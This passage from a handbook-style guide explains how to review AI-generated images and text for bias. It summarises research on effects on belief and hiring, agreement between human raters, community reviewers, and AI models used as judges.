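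There is less work on text. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to match photographs of strangers. Participants already tended to choose traits that fit gender stereotypes. This tendency grew when what they believed was an AI suggested stereotypical traits, and reversed when it suggested the opposite traits. Without a description, suggestions that went against the stereotype influenced participants less than those that fit it, but they became more persuasive when GPT-3.5 wrote a description to go with them. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the finding is about readers, who have changed less than the models. The faces were all young and white, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to a description of an older worker.

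One likely reason this result differs from that of the photo-search experiment, which found no effect on beliefs, is that the questions here matched the pictures more closely. A person who has just seen six male accountants and has to guess how many accountants are men will naturally use what they've seen, or may guess what the researcher is after. A picture of a woman with a wrongly labelled oven has much less bearing on questions about women in general. Wang, Bai and colleagues think the harm may be too slow and diffuse for a single session to detect. They may be right, but the same explanation would fit any failure to find an effect, so it shouldn't count as evidence that an effect exists.

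### What employers do

Changed beliefs matter most when the person holding them is about to make a decision. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025) reports an experiment with 459 Americans in which googling pictures of occupations changed participants' beliefs about the age and sex of people in those jobs, and also changed their hiring preferences. This is the closest thing to a test of the handbook's account, although it used search results and the preferences had no consequences for anyone.

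*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that found an effect no check for stereotypes would have caught. The researchers first asked 27 image generators for pictures of people in occupations such as doctor, cook and nurse, without mentioning looks. American raters found the faces from all 23 generators with enough rated images more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

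The researchers then asked 570 people to assess applicants for a customer service job. Depending on the group, some of the applications had untouched photographs of real people, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces. Every group also assessed the same 12 real candidates. People in the group with AI faces put 72.5% of those 12 through to interview, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw only untouched photographs. They also rated the 12 as less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

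About five in every hundred real candidates lost an interview because of the faces next to theirs. If the clinic's poster shows nine flawless nurses, the next real applicant may suffer from the comparison even though the poster stereotypes nobody. But the researchers deliberately picked very attractive AI faces, rated 5.75 on average against 2.99 for the real ones, so ordinary output could have a much smaller effect. They couldn't tell whether attractiveness or something else about the faces caused the effect, and they tested only one job and one session.

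The effect is far larger when an AI system recommends particular people. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people short job descriptions, each with five CVs, and had them choose three candidates for each job. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good CVs, and the fifth lacked the qualifications. Without AI recommendations, people chose white and other candidates at the same rate. When the recommendations favoured one group, people chose that group up to 90% of the time. Some participants who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them.

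Wilson and colleagues wrote the recommendations themselves, and the most extreme version favoured one group every time, so 90% is close to an upper limit. The milder version, based on real language models' preferences, also shifted people's choices toward its recommendations. Participants who took an implicit association test before looking at the CVs selected candidates who went against the stereotype 13% more often. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey finding that 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools don't reject anyone without human review. If reviewers mostly accept what the tool suggests, this review protects applicants less than it appears to.

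A reviewer should treat "Older workers can find new software difficult" very differently from "I recommend Daniel, 29, for the course over Margaret, 58", because the second sentence compares two people for one place on the course, and someone will probably act on it that day.

### From the laboratory to the handbook

Multiplying an experiment's effect by the number of people who see similar pictures is a worthless way to estimate the effect on a community. If Stable Diffusion's headshots moved participants' choices by six percentage points, it doesn't follow that 60,000 of every million people who see such pictures would imagine a different financial manager. The participants saw the same kind of picture repeatedly and answered straight afterwards. People outside a laboratory see one picture in passing. They also know real financial managers, or watch films about them, and may never have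 to choose one.

The studies could also underestimate the effect. No experiment has tested what happens when someone sees the same slant every week for ten years, and we can't infer that from a three-day follow-up. Most of these studies recruited Americans, and most dealt with gender or race. Very few covered disability, religion or caste. From this evidence, the employer's reviewer can honestly write that the handbook paragraph *could* influence a manager, but not how many managers it would influence or for how long.

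### Lost work and later models

When a charity generates a picture, it may not hire the photographer, model or guide it would otherwise have paid. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) lists "labor and creativity" among the effects that evaluators should look at, but there seem to be no good figures on how much work members of depicted communities lose in this way. For a single picture, the reviewer can make a fair estimate by asking what the organisation would have done otherwise. If it would have used an old photograph from its files, for example, no one has lost paid work.

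Reuse is the most speculative route. A published picture can turn up on other sites, and developers who gather web pages may train the next model on it. Glickman and Sharot built a small version of this loop. They asked 50 people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers classified 65% of the groups as sad. New participants who saw the classifier's answers went from answering "sad" 50% of the time to 61% over the session, whereas people who saw other people's answers didn't drift. The classifier exaggerated the bias most when the training answers were noisy. When it was trained on random answers with a 3% tilt towards "sad", it classified every group as sad.

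This is good evidence that training can magnify a small slant and that people can then adopt it. It is much weaker evidence that one charity's picture would have this effect, because the picture would be one file among billions and the developer might filter it out. The argument is stronger for a type of picture that hundreds of organisations publish, but somebody would still need to trace those pictures into a training set and show that they changed the next generator's output.

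### Who is affected, and how badly

An impact assessment is a written estimate, made before people use a system, of whom it could affect and how. It usually starts with people who will never use the system. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* gives the example of software that writes up a doctor's notes. The doctor is the user, but the notes also affect the patient, the patient's family, the insurer and the hospital's managers. The list could continue indefinitely, and the survey gives no rule for where to end it. It suggests looking for people who have little say in the design, people most likely to be harmed now or later, and people who might benefit in unplanned ways.

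Solaiman and colleagues consider any effect a system has on individuals or groups, however long it takes to appear, and pay most attention to the people it marginalizes. That scope suits a model's developer but is too wide for someone who has to approve a leaflet within a few days. The reviewer can get most of the benefit by listing three or four groups and asking the same five questions about each.

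Reviewers should judge the severity of a harm separately from the number of people affected. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights judge an impact by how grave it is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can put it right. Suppose 2,000 pupils see the clinic's poster and a few come away with a slightly narrower idea of who can be a nurse, while 30 patients read the line about fasting and one takes a dangerous dose. A reviewer who gave each case a single score based mainly on numbers would prioritize the poster, even though the dangerous dose is the more serious harm.

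**Reversibility** depends on whether the output can be withdrawn and whether its effect can be undone. The clinic can take down a poster in a minute but can't undo a dose that a patient has already taken. Canada's government grades its automated decision systems partly by how reversible their effects are, from brief and reversible to permanent. When harm would be hard to undo, the reviewer has good reason to hold the output back while checking it, even if the harm is unlikely.

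**Existing disadvantage** affects how much a loss matters. A 58-year-old who misses the database course after her managers have passed her over for ten years may not get another chance before she retires, whereas a 30-year-old can take the next one. Likewise, a patient who relies on the clinic's translation can't look up a confusing line elsewhere, as a patient who reads English can.

**Benefits forgone** are what people lose if the reviewer withholds the output. Reviewers easily forget them, because people don't complain about a leaflet they never saw. Withholding the whole diabetes leaflet because of its sentence on fasting would spare 30 patients that one bad sentence, but several hundred would not hear about a free check. Reviewers should compare the output with the best available alternative, which here is the same leaflet without that sentence.

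### An aid organisation's picture of poverty

Suppose a charity pays for school meals in northern Kenya. For an appeal in Britain, it asks an image generator for "a hungry child in an African village". The generator produces a picture of an invented boy, barefoot on cracked earth, holding up an empty bowl.

Charities were already arguing over AI-made pictures of extreme poverty in 2025. That October, *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies* reported that Arsenii Alenichev, who studies images in global health, had collected more than 100 of them from social media campaigns. Many showed the same empty plates and cracked ground. He thought organisations were using them because they were cheap and didn't require anyone's consent. The United Nations had also published a video with AI-generated re-enactments of sexual violence in war, and took it down after a journalist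 asked about it.

Defenders of such AI-generated pictures point first to the people who would otherwise be photographed. A photograph of a hungry or abused child can be linked to that child for life, and a parent who depends on the charity may not feel free to refuse. Plan International gave this kind of reason for using such pictures in its 2023 campaign. Critics such as Fairpicture and Mensen met een Missie are more concerned about the community, whose members all have a stake in the picture but cannot refuse it.

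Each side is right about the people it has in mind, so the charity's reviewer has to consider the child, the community and a few other groups.

**Who is affected without being a user?** The first people to consider are those of the district and Kenyans in Britain, such as a girl whose classmates see the advert at the bus stop. Others are the pupils who need the meals and the photographers in Kenya whom the charity might have hired. The donors are users in a sense, and some may feel cheated if they learn that they gave money for a boy who doesn't exist.

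**How severe is the harm, and how many people does it affect?** The girl at the bus stop is likely to face embarrassment or teasing, a real but usually limited harm. The district could be harmed by a change in what outsiders believe about it, and perhaps by what tourists, investors or officials decide as a result. The experiments on pictures of occupations make a change in belief plausible, but none of them tested pictures of poverty, so the reviewer can't estimate its size. If 400,000 people see the advert, exposure is large, but 400,000 isn't the number of people harmed. Missing school meals is a severe harm for each child affected.

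**Could the charity undo it?** The charity can end the campaign but can't recall copies of the picture. An "AI-generated" label would deal with the deception, but it probably wouldn't stop the picture from affecting what people believe, going by the experiments of AlDahoul and colleagues.

**Do these people start at a disadvantage?** Yes. British readers have seen decades of charity appeals showing hungry African children and little else about northern Kenya, so the advert adds to an already one-sided portrayal. The people there also have almost no say in how a British charity portrays them, which is a reason to show some of them the draft.

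**What would be lost without it?** The best defence of the generated picture is that it raises money for meals. Without it, the charity would lose only the difference between what this picture and the next best one raise, which it can test. For example, it might send each version of the appeal to 10,000 people and receive 220 gifts with the generated boy and 200 with a photograph of the school cook serving lunch. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.4, so chance could easily explain it. If a larger test confirmed the gap, the charity would have to choose between more meals and a more truthful picture of the district, and it should say openly which it chose and why.

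The reviewer rejects the image of the boy with the bowl. The charity can protect children's privacy without inventing a child, by paying a photographer from the region to take a picture of the cook, an adult who can refuse. Her picture would also show donors what their money buys.

The answer could differ for an appeal about child marriage, where a photograph might put a real girl in danger and no adult could stand in for her. Even then, the charity could use an image that is clearly a drawing instead of a realistic face. The drawing would protect the girl just as well, and donors wouldn't mistake it for evidence of a real event. The reviewer would still need to check how it portrays her and the people around her.

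## Who should review, and how far do reviewers agree?

The charity's reviewer decided alone to reject the image of the boy with the bowl, and a colleague might have approved it. Researchers test how much a verdict depends on the reviewer by having several people judge the same outputs on the same form and comparing their answers.

The best-documented form was built for medicine. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, describe a rubric that they developed at Google for AI-written answers to medical questions. Earlier Google studies had asked only whether an answer was inaccurate or biased for some group. Pfohl and colleagues consulted nine experts on technology and equity, held sessions with five physicians and studied the model's own failures. They ended up with six dimensions of bias:

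| Dimension | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate for some groups | An answer about joint health says that young people aren't at risk |
| Leaves out some people's experiences | An answer about incontinence covers only women who have given birth |
| Stereotypes | An answer about a patient who wants a birth without medication uses a stock phrase for women of her group |
| Omits structural causes | An answer says that a group's cancers are found late, but not that its members have poorer access to testing |
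| Accepts a biased premise | An answer about heart disease repeats the insult in the question |
| Could withhold resources or information | One group gets worse information about malaria than another |

Reviewers need to see the user's question along with the chatbot's answer, because they can't otherwise tell whether the answer accepts a premise in the question.

The rubric comes in three forms. On the form for a single answer, the rater chooses no bias, minor bias or significant bias, then ticks the dimensions that apply. On the form for a pair of answers to one question, the rater picks the more biased answer or calls a tie. On the form for counterfactual pairs, the rater first says whether the ideal answers to the two questions would differ, then how the actual answers differ, and finally whether they indicate bias. This order is sensible because a difference between two groups' answers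 is sometimes correct, as with the diabetes leaflet.

### Three groups of raters

Eleven physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 members of the American public ("consumers") gave 17,099 ratings. The model tested, Med-PaLM 2, is now outdated, so its rates of bias matter less than how the raters behaved.

Equity experts and physicians reported bias at similar rates in answers to questions designed to provoke it, 12.6% and 14.1%. Equity experts reported it in 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions. But on a mixed set of 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings, equity experts in 22.0%, and consumers in about 43%. At least three people from each group normally rated each answer in this set.

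Among consumers, age made the largest difference. People aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings and people over 65 in 22%. The gap was widest for missing structural causes, stereotypes and lack of inclusion. Black participants reported bias more often than white participants (59% versus 37%), while men and women didn't differ significantly.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may look for biological explanations, equity experts for social ones, and consumers for a match with their own lives. Consumers may also have reported bias out of caution when they couldn't judge the medical content. The study can't separate these possibilities, so the consumers' higher rate of reported bias doesn't prove that they saw more real faults.

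The review form also affected the results. Equity experts found bias in 3% of answers to ordinary questions when they saw the answers one at a time. When they saw each answer next to one from an older model, they judged one of the two more biased in 21% of cases, usually the older model's. A reviewer with two drafts should therefore compare them side by side.

The most worrying result concerns Med-PaLM 2's answer to a question about differences in skin thickness between Black and white people. The answer was that Black skin tends to be thicker, a long-standing medical misconception. Five physicians and five equity experts reviewed it, and only one person in each group reported bias. The older model's answer, that skin thickness isn't related to colour, was correct. Yet when the equity experts compared the two answers, two thought the false one was less biased and only one thought the true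 one was.

Eight of the ten experts made the same wrong judgment about the skin answer. They may have been tired, since the typical physician in the study rated 344 items at about 65 seconds each, and one rated 3,006. They may also not have known the facts. A reviewer with more time and a reference book would probably have done better than a larger panel working at that speed.

### What an agreement coefficient measures

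Reviewers who seldom report anything will agree most of the time by luck. Suppose two reviewers each check 100 outputs and each flags 10, but they have only 3 flagged outputs in common. They agree on those 3 and on the 83 that neither flagged, which makes 86%. If each had picked 10 outputs at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

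κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters and also works with missing ratings and graded scales. For these two reviewers, it is about 0.23. Randolph's kappa assumes that guesses would be split evenly between the options, so chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is 50%. This gives the same two reviewers a much higher score of 0.72.

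Pfohl and colleagues report the last two measures for whether an answer on the mixed set contained any bias. The majority column counts "minor" and "significant" bias as separate answers.

| Raters | Ratings that reported bias | Answers with a majority for bias | Randolph's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 2% | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Health equity experts | 22% | 8% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
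| Consumers | 43% | 21% | 0.52 | 0.02 |

The physicians were the most consistent group by Randolph's kappa, and two of them would have given the same answer about 87% of the time. But nearly all of that agreement was on answers that neither thought biased. Their agreement on which answers were biased was barely better than chance by alpha. The two figures for consumers are hard to reconcile, because a Randolph's kappa of 0.52 would normally go with an alpha of about 0.5 when 43% of ratings report bias, so it is safer to rely on neither. A coefficient is hard to interpret unless the report also names the measure and gives the share of items that raters flagged.

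Reviewers of counterfactual pairs disagreed about whether the two ideal answers should differ at all, with an alpha of 0.28 among physicians and −0.07 among equity experts. The equity experts had no shared view of when a patient's identity should change the advice, which a reviewer has to decide before calling a difference unfair.

### Error, vagueness or a real difference of view

Low agreement can have several causes, and the coefficient doesn't show which one is responsible. One is factual error. For example, reviewers who disagree about skin thickness can settle the question by looking it up. Reviewers also make errors through carelessness, and those who contradict themselves are unlikely to agree with each other. An easy way to detect carelessness is to include a few of the same items again, unannounced, a week later.

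Reviewers also disagree when a form is vague, because each person applies a private standard to a question like "Is this respectful?" A concrete list can improve agreement, as Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) show in *Harm is not Universal*. The Microsoft researchers worked with disability experts and two advocacy organisations to define six faults for pictures of blind people and six for pictures of people with dwarfism. The faults include covering a blind person's eyes inappropriately, misusing a cane, making an adult with dwarfism look like a child, and giving a woman or child with dwarfism a beard. Experts then checked 100 pictures for each community. Their agreement on whether a picture had any fault, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65 for blindness and 0.97 for dwarfism. In the medical study, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance in a similar way, never reached 0.3.

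The full set had 1,200 pictures per community, generated from community members' descriptions of how they wished to appear in everyday life. The experts found at least one fault in 32% of the pictures of blind people and 37.5% of those of people with dwarfism. However, reviewers using the same list could agree perfectly while overlooking a problem it doesn't mention, such as pity.

People can also understand a question in the same way and answer it differently. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four people with experience of disability judged 525 AI answers, with two people judging each one. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.31. Agreement was highest on physical danger and stereotyping and lowest on erasure (0.18) and pity (0.09). Because all four used the same rubric throughout, Kim, Tanase and Mallon attribute the low figures to real disagreement among disabled people about what counts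 as pity. That is plausible, but pity is also harder to define than physical injury, and more precise wording might have reduced the disagreement.

The same four people also rated the prompts on a five-point scale. Their typical scores ranged from 2 for one rater to 4 for another, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. Reviewers who give very different scores may therefore still agree on what to fix first.

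Reviewers can often find the cause of a dispute if each points to the words or part of the image that led to their answer. If they point to different things, one of them may have missed something. If they point to the same thing but label it differently, the form needs revising. If they point to the same thing and describe it the same way but still disagree about whether it is acceptable, more training won't help, and someone has to decide and record the dissent.

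### How the votes are counted

The rule for combining verdicts can matter as much as the choice of reviewers. Suppose three reviewers work independently and each has a one-in-five chance of reporting a particular fault, which is how often the experts caught the claim about skin. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The chance that at least two do is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10%, so a majority rule would find the fault less often than one reviewer working alone.

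A majority rule is better at preventing false alarms. If three reviewers each independently flag 5% of harmless outputs, acting on any single flag would delay 14% of those outputs, while a majority rule would delay fewer than 1%. For a leaflet or a poster, a false alarm usually takes only a few minutes to discuss, so one flag should be enough to trigger a second look, but not to reject the piece.

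The rule for combining raters' votes can change a published statistic. Pfohl and colleagues found that the rate of bias and the gap between groups of raters both rose when one vote was enough to count an answer as biased, and both fell under majority voting. Readers of a figure such as "8% of answers were biased" therefore need to know which rule produced it.

The arithmetic also assumes that every reviewer has the same chance of noticing the fault. Suppose a panel has one blind member and two sighted ones, and only the blind member knows that nobody holds a cane that way. She will report the fault and be outvoted every time. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a paper on hateful posts, argues for analysing the ratings of people in the targeted group separately, because a majority vote discards what they know when they are outnumbered.

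A tie-breaker can cause the same loss. In the DisaBench study, the two raters disagreed on 143 of the 525 answers, and a fifth person settled those cases, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe. That person was an expert in testing AI systems but had no lived experience of disability, and reported fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the case.

### What members of a community notice

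Members of a depicted group often know facts that a general panel lacks. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, ran focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Participants proposed prompts, the researchers ran them on four image generators, and participants discussed the results. Those generators are long out of date, but the kinds of fault participants found are still worth looking for.

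Bangladeshi participants noticed that pictures for their country's Language Day, which honours the struggle for Bengali, had Hindi lettering. One participant thought the men in turbans in pictures of the Bangladesh Liberation War looked like Indian soldiers. An outsider would probably have approved both sets of pictures as suitably South Asian. Pakistani participants objected to seeing a headscarf on every Muslim woman in every scene, but not to headscarves in pictures of Eid.

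The prompt "A Dalit family celebrating Diwali in their house" produced an image of an upper-caste celebration. Dalits are at the bottom of the Hindu caste hierarchy, and a participant who was a Dalit academic explained what was wrong. She also pointed out that pictures of Dalit daily life showed dirt and hardship but none of the community's songs, dances or art. Other Indians in the room might not have noticed these problems, and a list of approved symbols for "India" would not have helped.

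Later community work has found similar gaps. In the workshops behind *Back to the Communities* (2025), one concern was that a generator might show chapati or Ethiopian injera in place of canjeero, a Somali flatbread. One participant would have preferred a refusal stating that the model had no information about the community. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) summarises studies with disabled participants, which found that generators tended to show disabled people as sad or lonely wheelchair users and sometimes made the equipment more prominent than the person.

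In text, the important faults may look like helpful answers. One answer in the DisaBench study told a blind person to touch a hot pan to find out whether an egg was done. In another case, a user who felt unsafe leaving home asked for a list of everything that could go wrong outside, and the answer provided it. Someone who has lived with agoraphobia can see that the list makes the fear worse, but a reviewer who checks only for insults and false statements would find nothing wrong with it.

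### Measuring the difference that the panel makes

Focus groups show what members can notice, but not how often a different panel would change a verdict. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this on a large scale with a dataset called DIVE. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups of roughly equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups. Between 20 and 30 of them viewed each of 1,000 generated images with its prompt, then rated how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it. They could also answer "unsure".

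Overall agreement was 0.24. It would probably be higher for everyday pictures, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose images that earlier raters had disagreed about.

Rastogi and colleagues found real but modest differences between groups. When a Black rater and a white rater gave the same image different scores for harm to themselves, the estimated probability that the Black rater's score was higher was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference between the groups. In the same comparison between women and men, the probability that the woman's score was higher was 0.55. Both gaps shrank when people rated harm to others.

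To see how this would affect decisions, the researchers simulated small panels. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, and looked for images that the group's panel would usually reject and the other panel would usually pass. Among the 450 images that involved bias, they found 24 to 28 of these for each of the South Asian, Latino and Black groups. White panels, by contrast, usually passed 17 images that non-white panels usually rejected. The make-up of a five-person panel would therefore change the verdict on about one biased image in 20, enough for a publisher who approves thousands of pictures a year to let through a fair number of avoidable faults.

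Training a panel in a written policy didn't substitute for a diverse one. Five raters trained in safety guidelines had previously judged the same images, and their majority verdict missed more of what the diverse raters called harmful in the "bias" category than for violence or sex. The comparison makes the trained raters look worse than a random sample would, because Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which those raters were split or had overruled the person who submitted the image. Nobody recorded the trained raters' backgrounds, so the difference could come from the policy or from who they were.

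The raters' comments help to explain the scores. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyses 5,372 of them. Many gave reasons that the form had no box for, such as fear, disgust, a distorted face or a picture that didn't match its prompt. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 raters chose "violent". Some said they saw blood, while others argued that the description made it clear it was paint. Without the prompt, they would have had only the red stain to judge by. A form should always have room for these reasons, because a score can't convey them.

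### When members disagree with each other

Still, one member of a group isn't an authority on the whole group. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had to speak English and were probably mostly urban and upper-class, and that they didn't recruit systematically by caste. In the DisaBench study, each rater gave the highest scores to the kinds of harm closest to their own disability. Kim, Tanase and Mallon say that four people can't represent everyone with a disability.

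Members of the same group may hardly agree at all. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQ+ and women raters about social media posts containing slurs that their own communities had partly reclaimed. One question was whether they would report the post as hate speech. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06 for the Black raters, 0.15 for the LGBTQ+ raters and 0.21 for the women. Telling raters to assume that the writer belonged to the group barely increased agreement. Only 21 people took part, nearly all recruited through networks of AI researchers. They had no training, so vague instructions may explain some of the disagreement. But people who share an identity have argued for decades about reclaiming slurs.

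Members of a group are sometimes less strict than outsiders. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 judgements of mostly short AI-generated posts about eight groups, half from members of the group discussed and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jews, and Black and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. An outsider who deletes everything doubtful may therefore remove posts that members would like to keep.

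A related worry is that group members will play down unflattering stereotypes of themselves. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) reports such "leniency". Participants scored how well known stereotypes were, from 1 to 5, and gave positive ones about their own nationality 4.27 but negative ones only 3.51. However, they scored negative stereotypes about other nationalities no higher, at 3.43, so the figures are better evidence of pride in positive stereotypes than of denial of negative ones.

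One response to this disagreement is to recruit reviewers by experience instead of identity. In *PluriHarms* (2026), the strongest predictors of higher harm ratings were how much online abuse people had experienced and how often they used social media. But selecting people for experience they report on a recruitment form may not be enough. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. The half with direct experience of the topic found the posts more relevant to their own lives but didn't rate them as more harmful.

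Some participants also had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own experience before they began. They gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for those who had no such conversation, and they agreed with each other less (an alpha of 0.07 against 0.11). Munir and colleagues argue that the conversation brought out different views that people already held, since a wish to please the researchers should have made the answers more alike. This argument isn't conclusive, because people can try to please in different ways, and a conversation about personal experience is a strong hint that the posts might be hurtful. Still, an editor who asks a colleague "Does this look all right?" is likely to get a quicker and less considered answer than one who first asks what the colleague knows about the subject.

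Editors can best answer the objection that no member speaks for everyone by not asking members for a verdict on the community's behalf. A Bangladeshi reviewer, for example, can simply point out that the alphabet is wrong. If a reviewer finds a phrase insulting, that is evidence that some readers will too, and several reviewers' answers are better evidence than one. If members disagree, the editor learns that any choice will bother somebody, which is more useful than a false consensus. Disagreement isn't a reason to leave members out, since outsiders also disagree with each other and usually know less.

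### What the work costs

Reviewing harmful material can be unpleasant, and the people best able to recognise an insult are often its targets. The South Korean students who spent hours drawing out prejudice against their own universities became markedly more distressed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* calls for at least proper pay, voluntary participation, clear warnings and mental-health support, and for care in deciding who speaks for a community.

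Researchers have tried several of these protections. DIVE's raters saw the prompt first and could skip the image. They received $22.50 for a session that took 37 minutes on average. Qadri and colleagues paid the local equivalent of $300 for two 90-minute discussions and a survey. The DisaBench raters worked for no more than 60 to 90 minutes at a time and could skip categories that upset them. Chance and colleagues offered a $45 gift card, but 61% of the people who had answered their first questionnaire never finished the task.

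Xu and colleagues spared community members most of the exposure to harmful images. Members wrote the prompts and advocacy organisations checked the definitions, but five researchers with long-standing ties to the two communities reviewed the 2,400 pictures. This division of labour works well when the faults are concrete enough for a trained person to recognise. It would work less well for pity or erasure, where the DisaBench study suggests that people reviewing in place of community members miss the subtle cases. New image models also make new mistakes, so community members still need to review new pictures from time to time.

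A small employer can't recruit 30 groups of raters and doesn't need to for the staff handbook. Two people could review the page separately and then compare notes, so the more senior one doesn't decide the matter by speaking first. If either objects, or if the page makes claims about a particular group, the employer could invite a few staff from that group to read it during paid hours. They should be able to decline without giving their manager a reason. The employer shouldn't send every page about age to the same 61-year-old, who has her own work to do and may be tired of being treated as the firm's expert on the subject.

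## Can an AI model fill in the checklist?

Two colleagues can review a handbook page in a few minutes, but a publisher with 10,000 generated captions can't find enough colleagues and may want an AI model to answer the questions instead. Koenitz and colleagues used an AI model as a judge to score stories, and Kumar and colleagues used one to look for stereotypes in thousands of completed sentences. Model judges are fast and cheap, but the evidence that their judgments match people's is weaker than their wide use suggests.

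### Setting up a judge

The person setting up an AI judge gives it the output, the questions and the permitted answers, and can also require evidence for each answer. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) print the full instructions for their judge in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*. They had 15 models describe 200 pictures of people, first with a prompt that didn't mention disability, then with nine prompts that each added that the person might have a particular kind of disability. In their example, a person working in a tidy office was described as "withdrawn and tense" once the prompt mentioned mental health.

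The judge compared each later description with the first. It answered "No", "Ambiguous" or "Yes" to three questions: whether the later description speculated about the person's abilities or feelings, whether it called the person brave or inspiring because of the disability, and whether it pitied them. It also noted refusals and quoted the phrases it based each answer on. By its count, the share of descriptions that speculated ranged from 3% for GPT-4o to 94% for Gemma 3 4B, though GPT-4o often declined to describe the person at all.

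This judge had no access to the pictures. It could detect that the second description had added something, but not an error that both descriptions shared, such as mistaking a white cane for an umbrella.

For the staff handbook, a judge's completed form might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text give a whole group the same trait? | Yes | "Older workers are loyal and patient" |
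| Does it recommend treating the group differently? | Yes | "a younger colleague should show them" |
| Does it leave out anyone who matters here? | Can't tell | None |

When the model quotes the text to support each answer, a reviewer can check the answer in seconds, and a simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the text. But a model that must quote something for every fault will probably miss erasure, because an omission leaves nothing to quote. The question about erasure therefore needs a written explanation instead.

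### Counting words instead

A word list is cheaper than a judge model and much easier to inspect. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) chose one for that reason, and because a second model would have made their results less stable. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, write 3,200 short texts about Christian and Muslim men and women at work. Their program marked a text as stereotyped if it contained any of 12 words, including "submissive", "emotional", "quiet" and "fanatical". A second list covered insults such as "lazy" and "untrustworthy".

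The handbook paragraph would pass because it contains none of these words, but "She found a quiet desk by the window" would fail. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that their list can't detect a stereotype that a text conveys by implication, through its plot or in words that aren't on the list.

False alarms may also have affected their main result. In the group with the highest rate, 23% of the stories contained a listed word, compared with 4% of the personnel memos. They conclude that the choice of prompt can reverse the verdict on a model. That is probably true, but stories also mention quiet rooms and emotional moments more often than memos do, and the program counted those as stereotypes.

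Word lists are best for checks that need no interpretation, such as finding a slur, a term the organisation has banned, or a missing "AI-generated" label.

### One question at a time

Many designers split a broad judgement into yes-or-no questions to make judges more consistent. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this with 12 judge models on news summaries and conversations. They replaced scores from 1 to 5 with questions such as whether every word was spelled correctly, and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. Agreement between judges rose by an average of 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

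The judges' agreement with human scores improved less evenly. On summaries, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.51 to 0.52 for GPT-4 Turbo. These models are old now, and neither the people nor the models in the study judged how a text portrayed a social group.

Yes-or-no answers increase agreement partly because they leave fewer ways to disagree. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement between AI judges and people rose by about 20 percentage points when the researchers removed partial credit, the middle of three grades. People differ in when they award partial credit. "Can't tell" serves a different purpose, so a judge should still have that option.

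Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran a more demanding test in October with recent models. Five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, scored summaries, medical conversations and chats under six versions of the guidelines. When the researchers split the guidelines into a list of smaller criteria but still asked for one overall score, the judges agreed slightly less on the summaries and medical conversations. The gain in *CheckEval* may therefore come more from the yes-or-no answers than from splitting the guidelines.

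Han and Kim then had a model rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. Agreement between judges rose by 0.069 for summaries, but no gain on the other two datasets met the threshold set in advance. Agreement with people did not detectably improve on any of the three. A panel of models can evidently interpret a question in the same way as each other but differently from people, so an organisation shouldn't treat five matching verdicts as independent.

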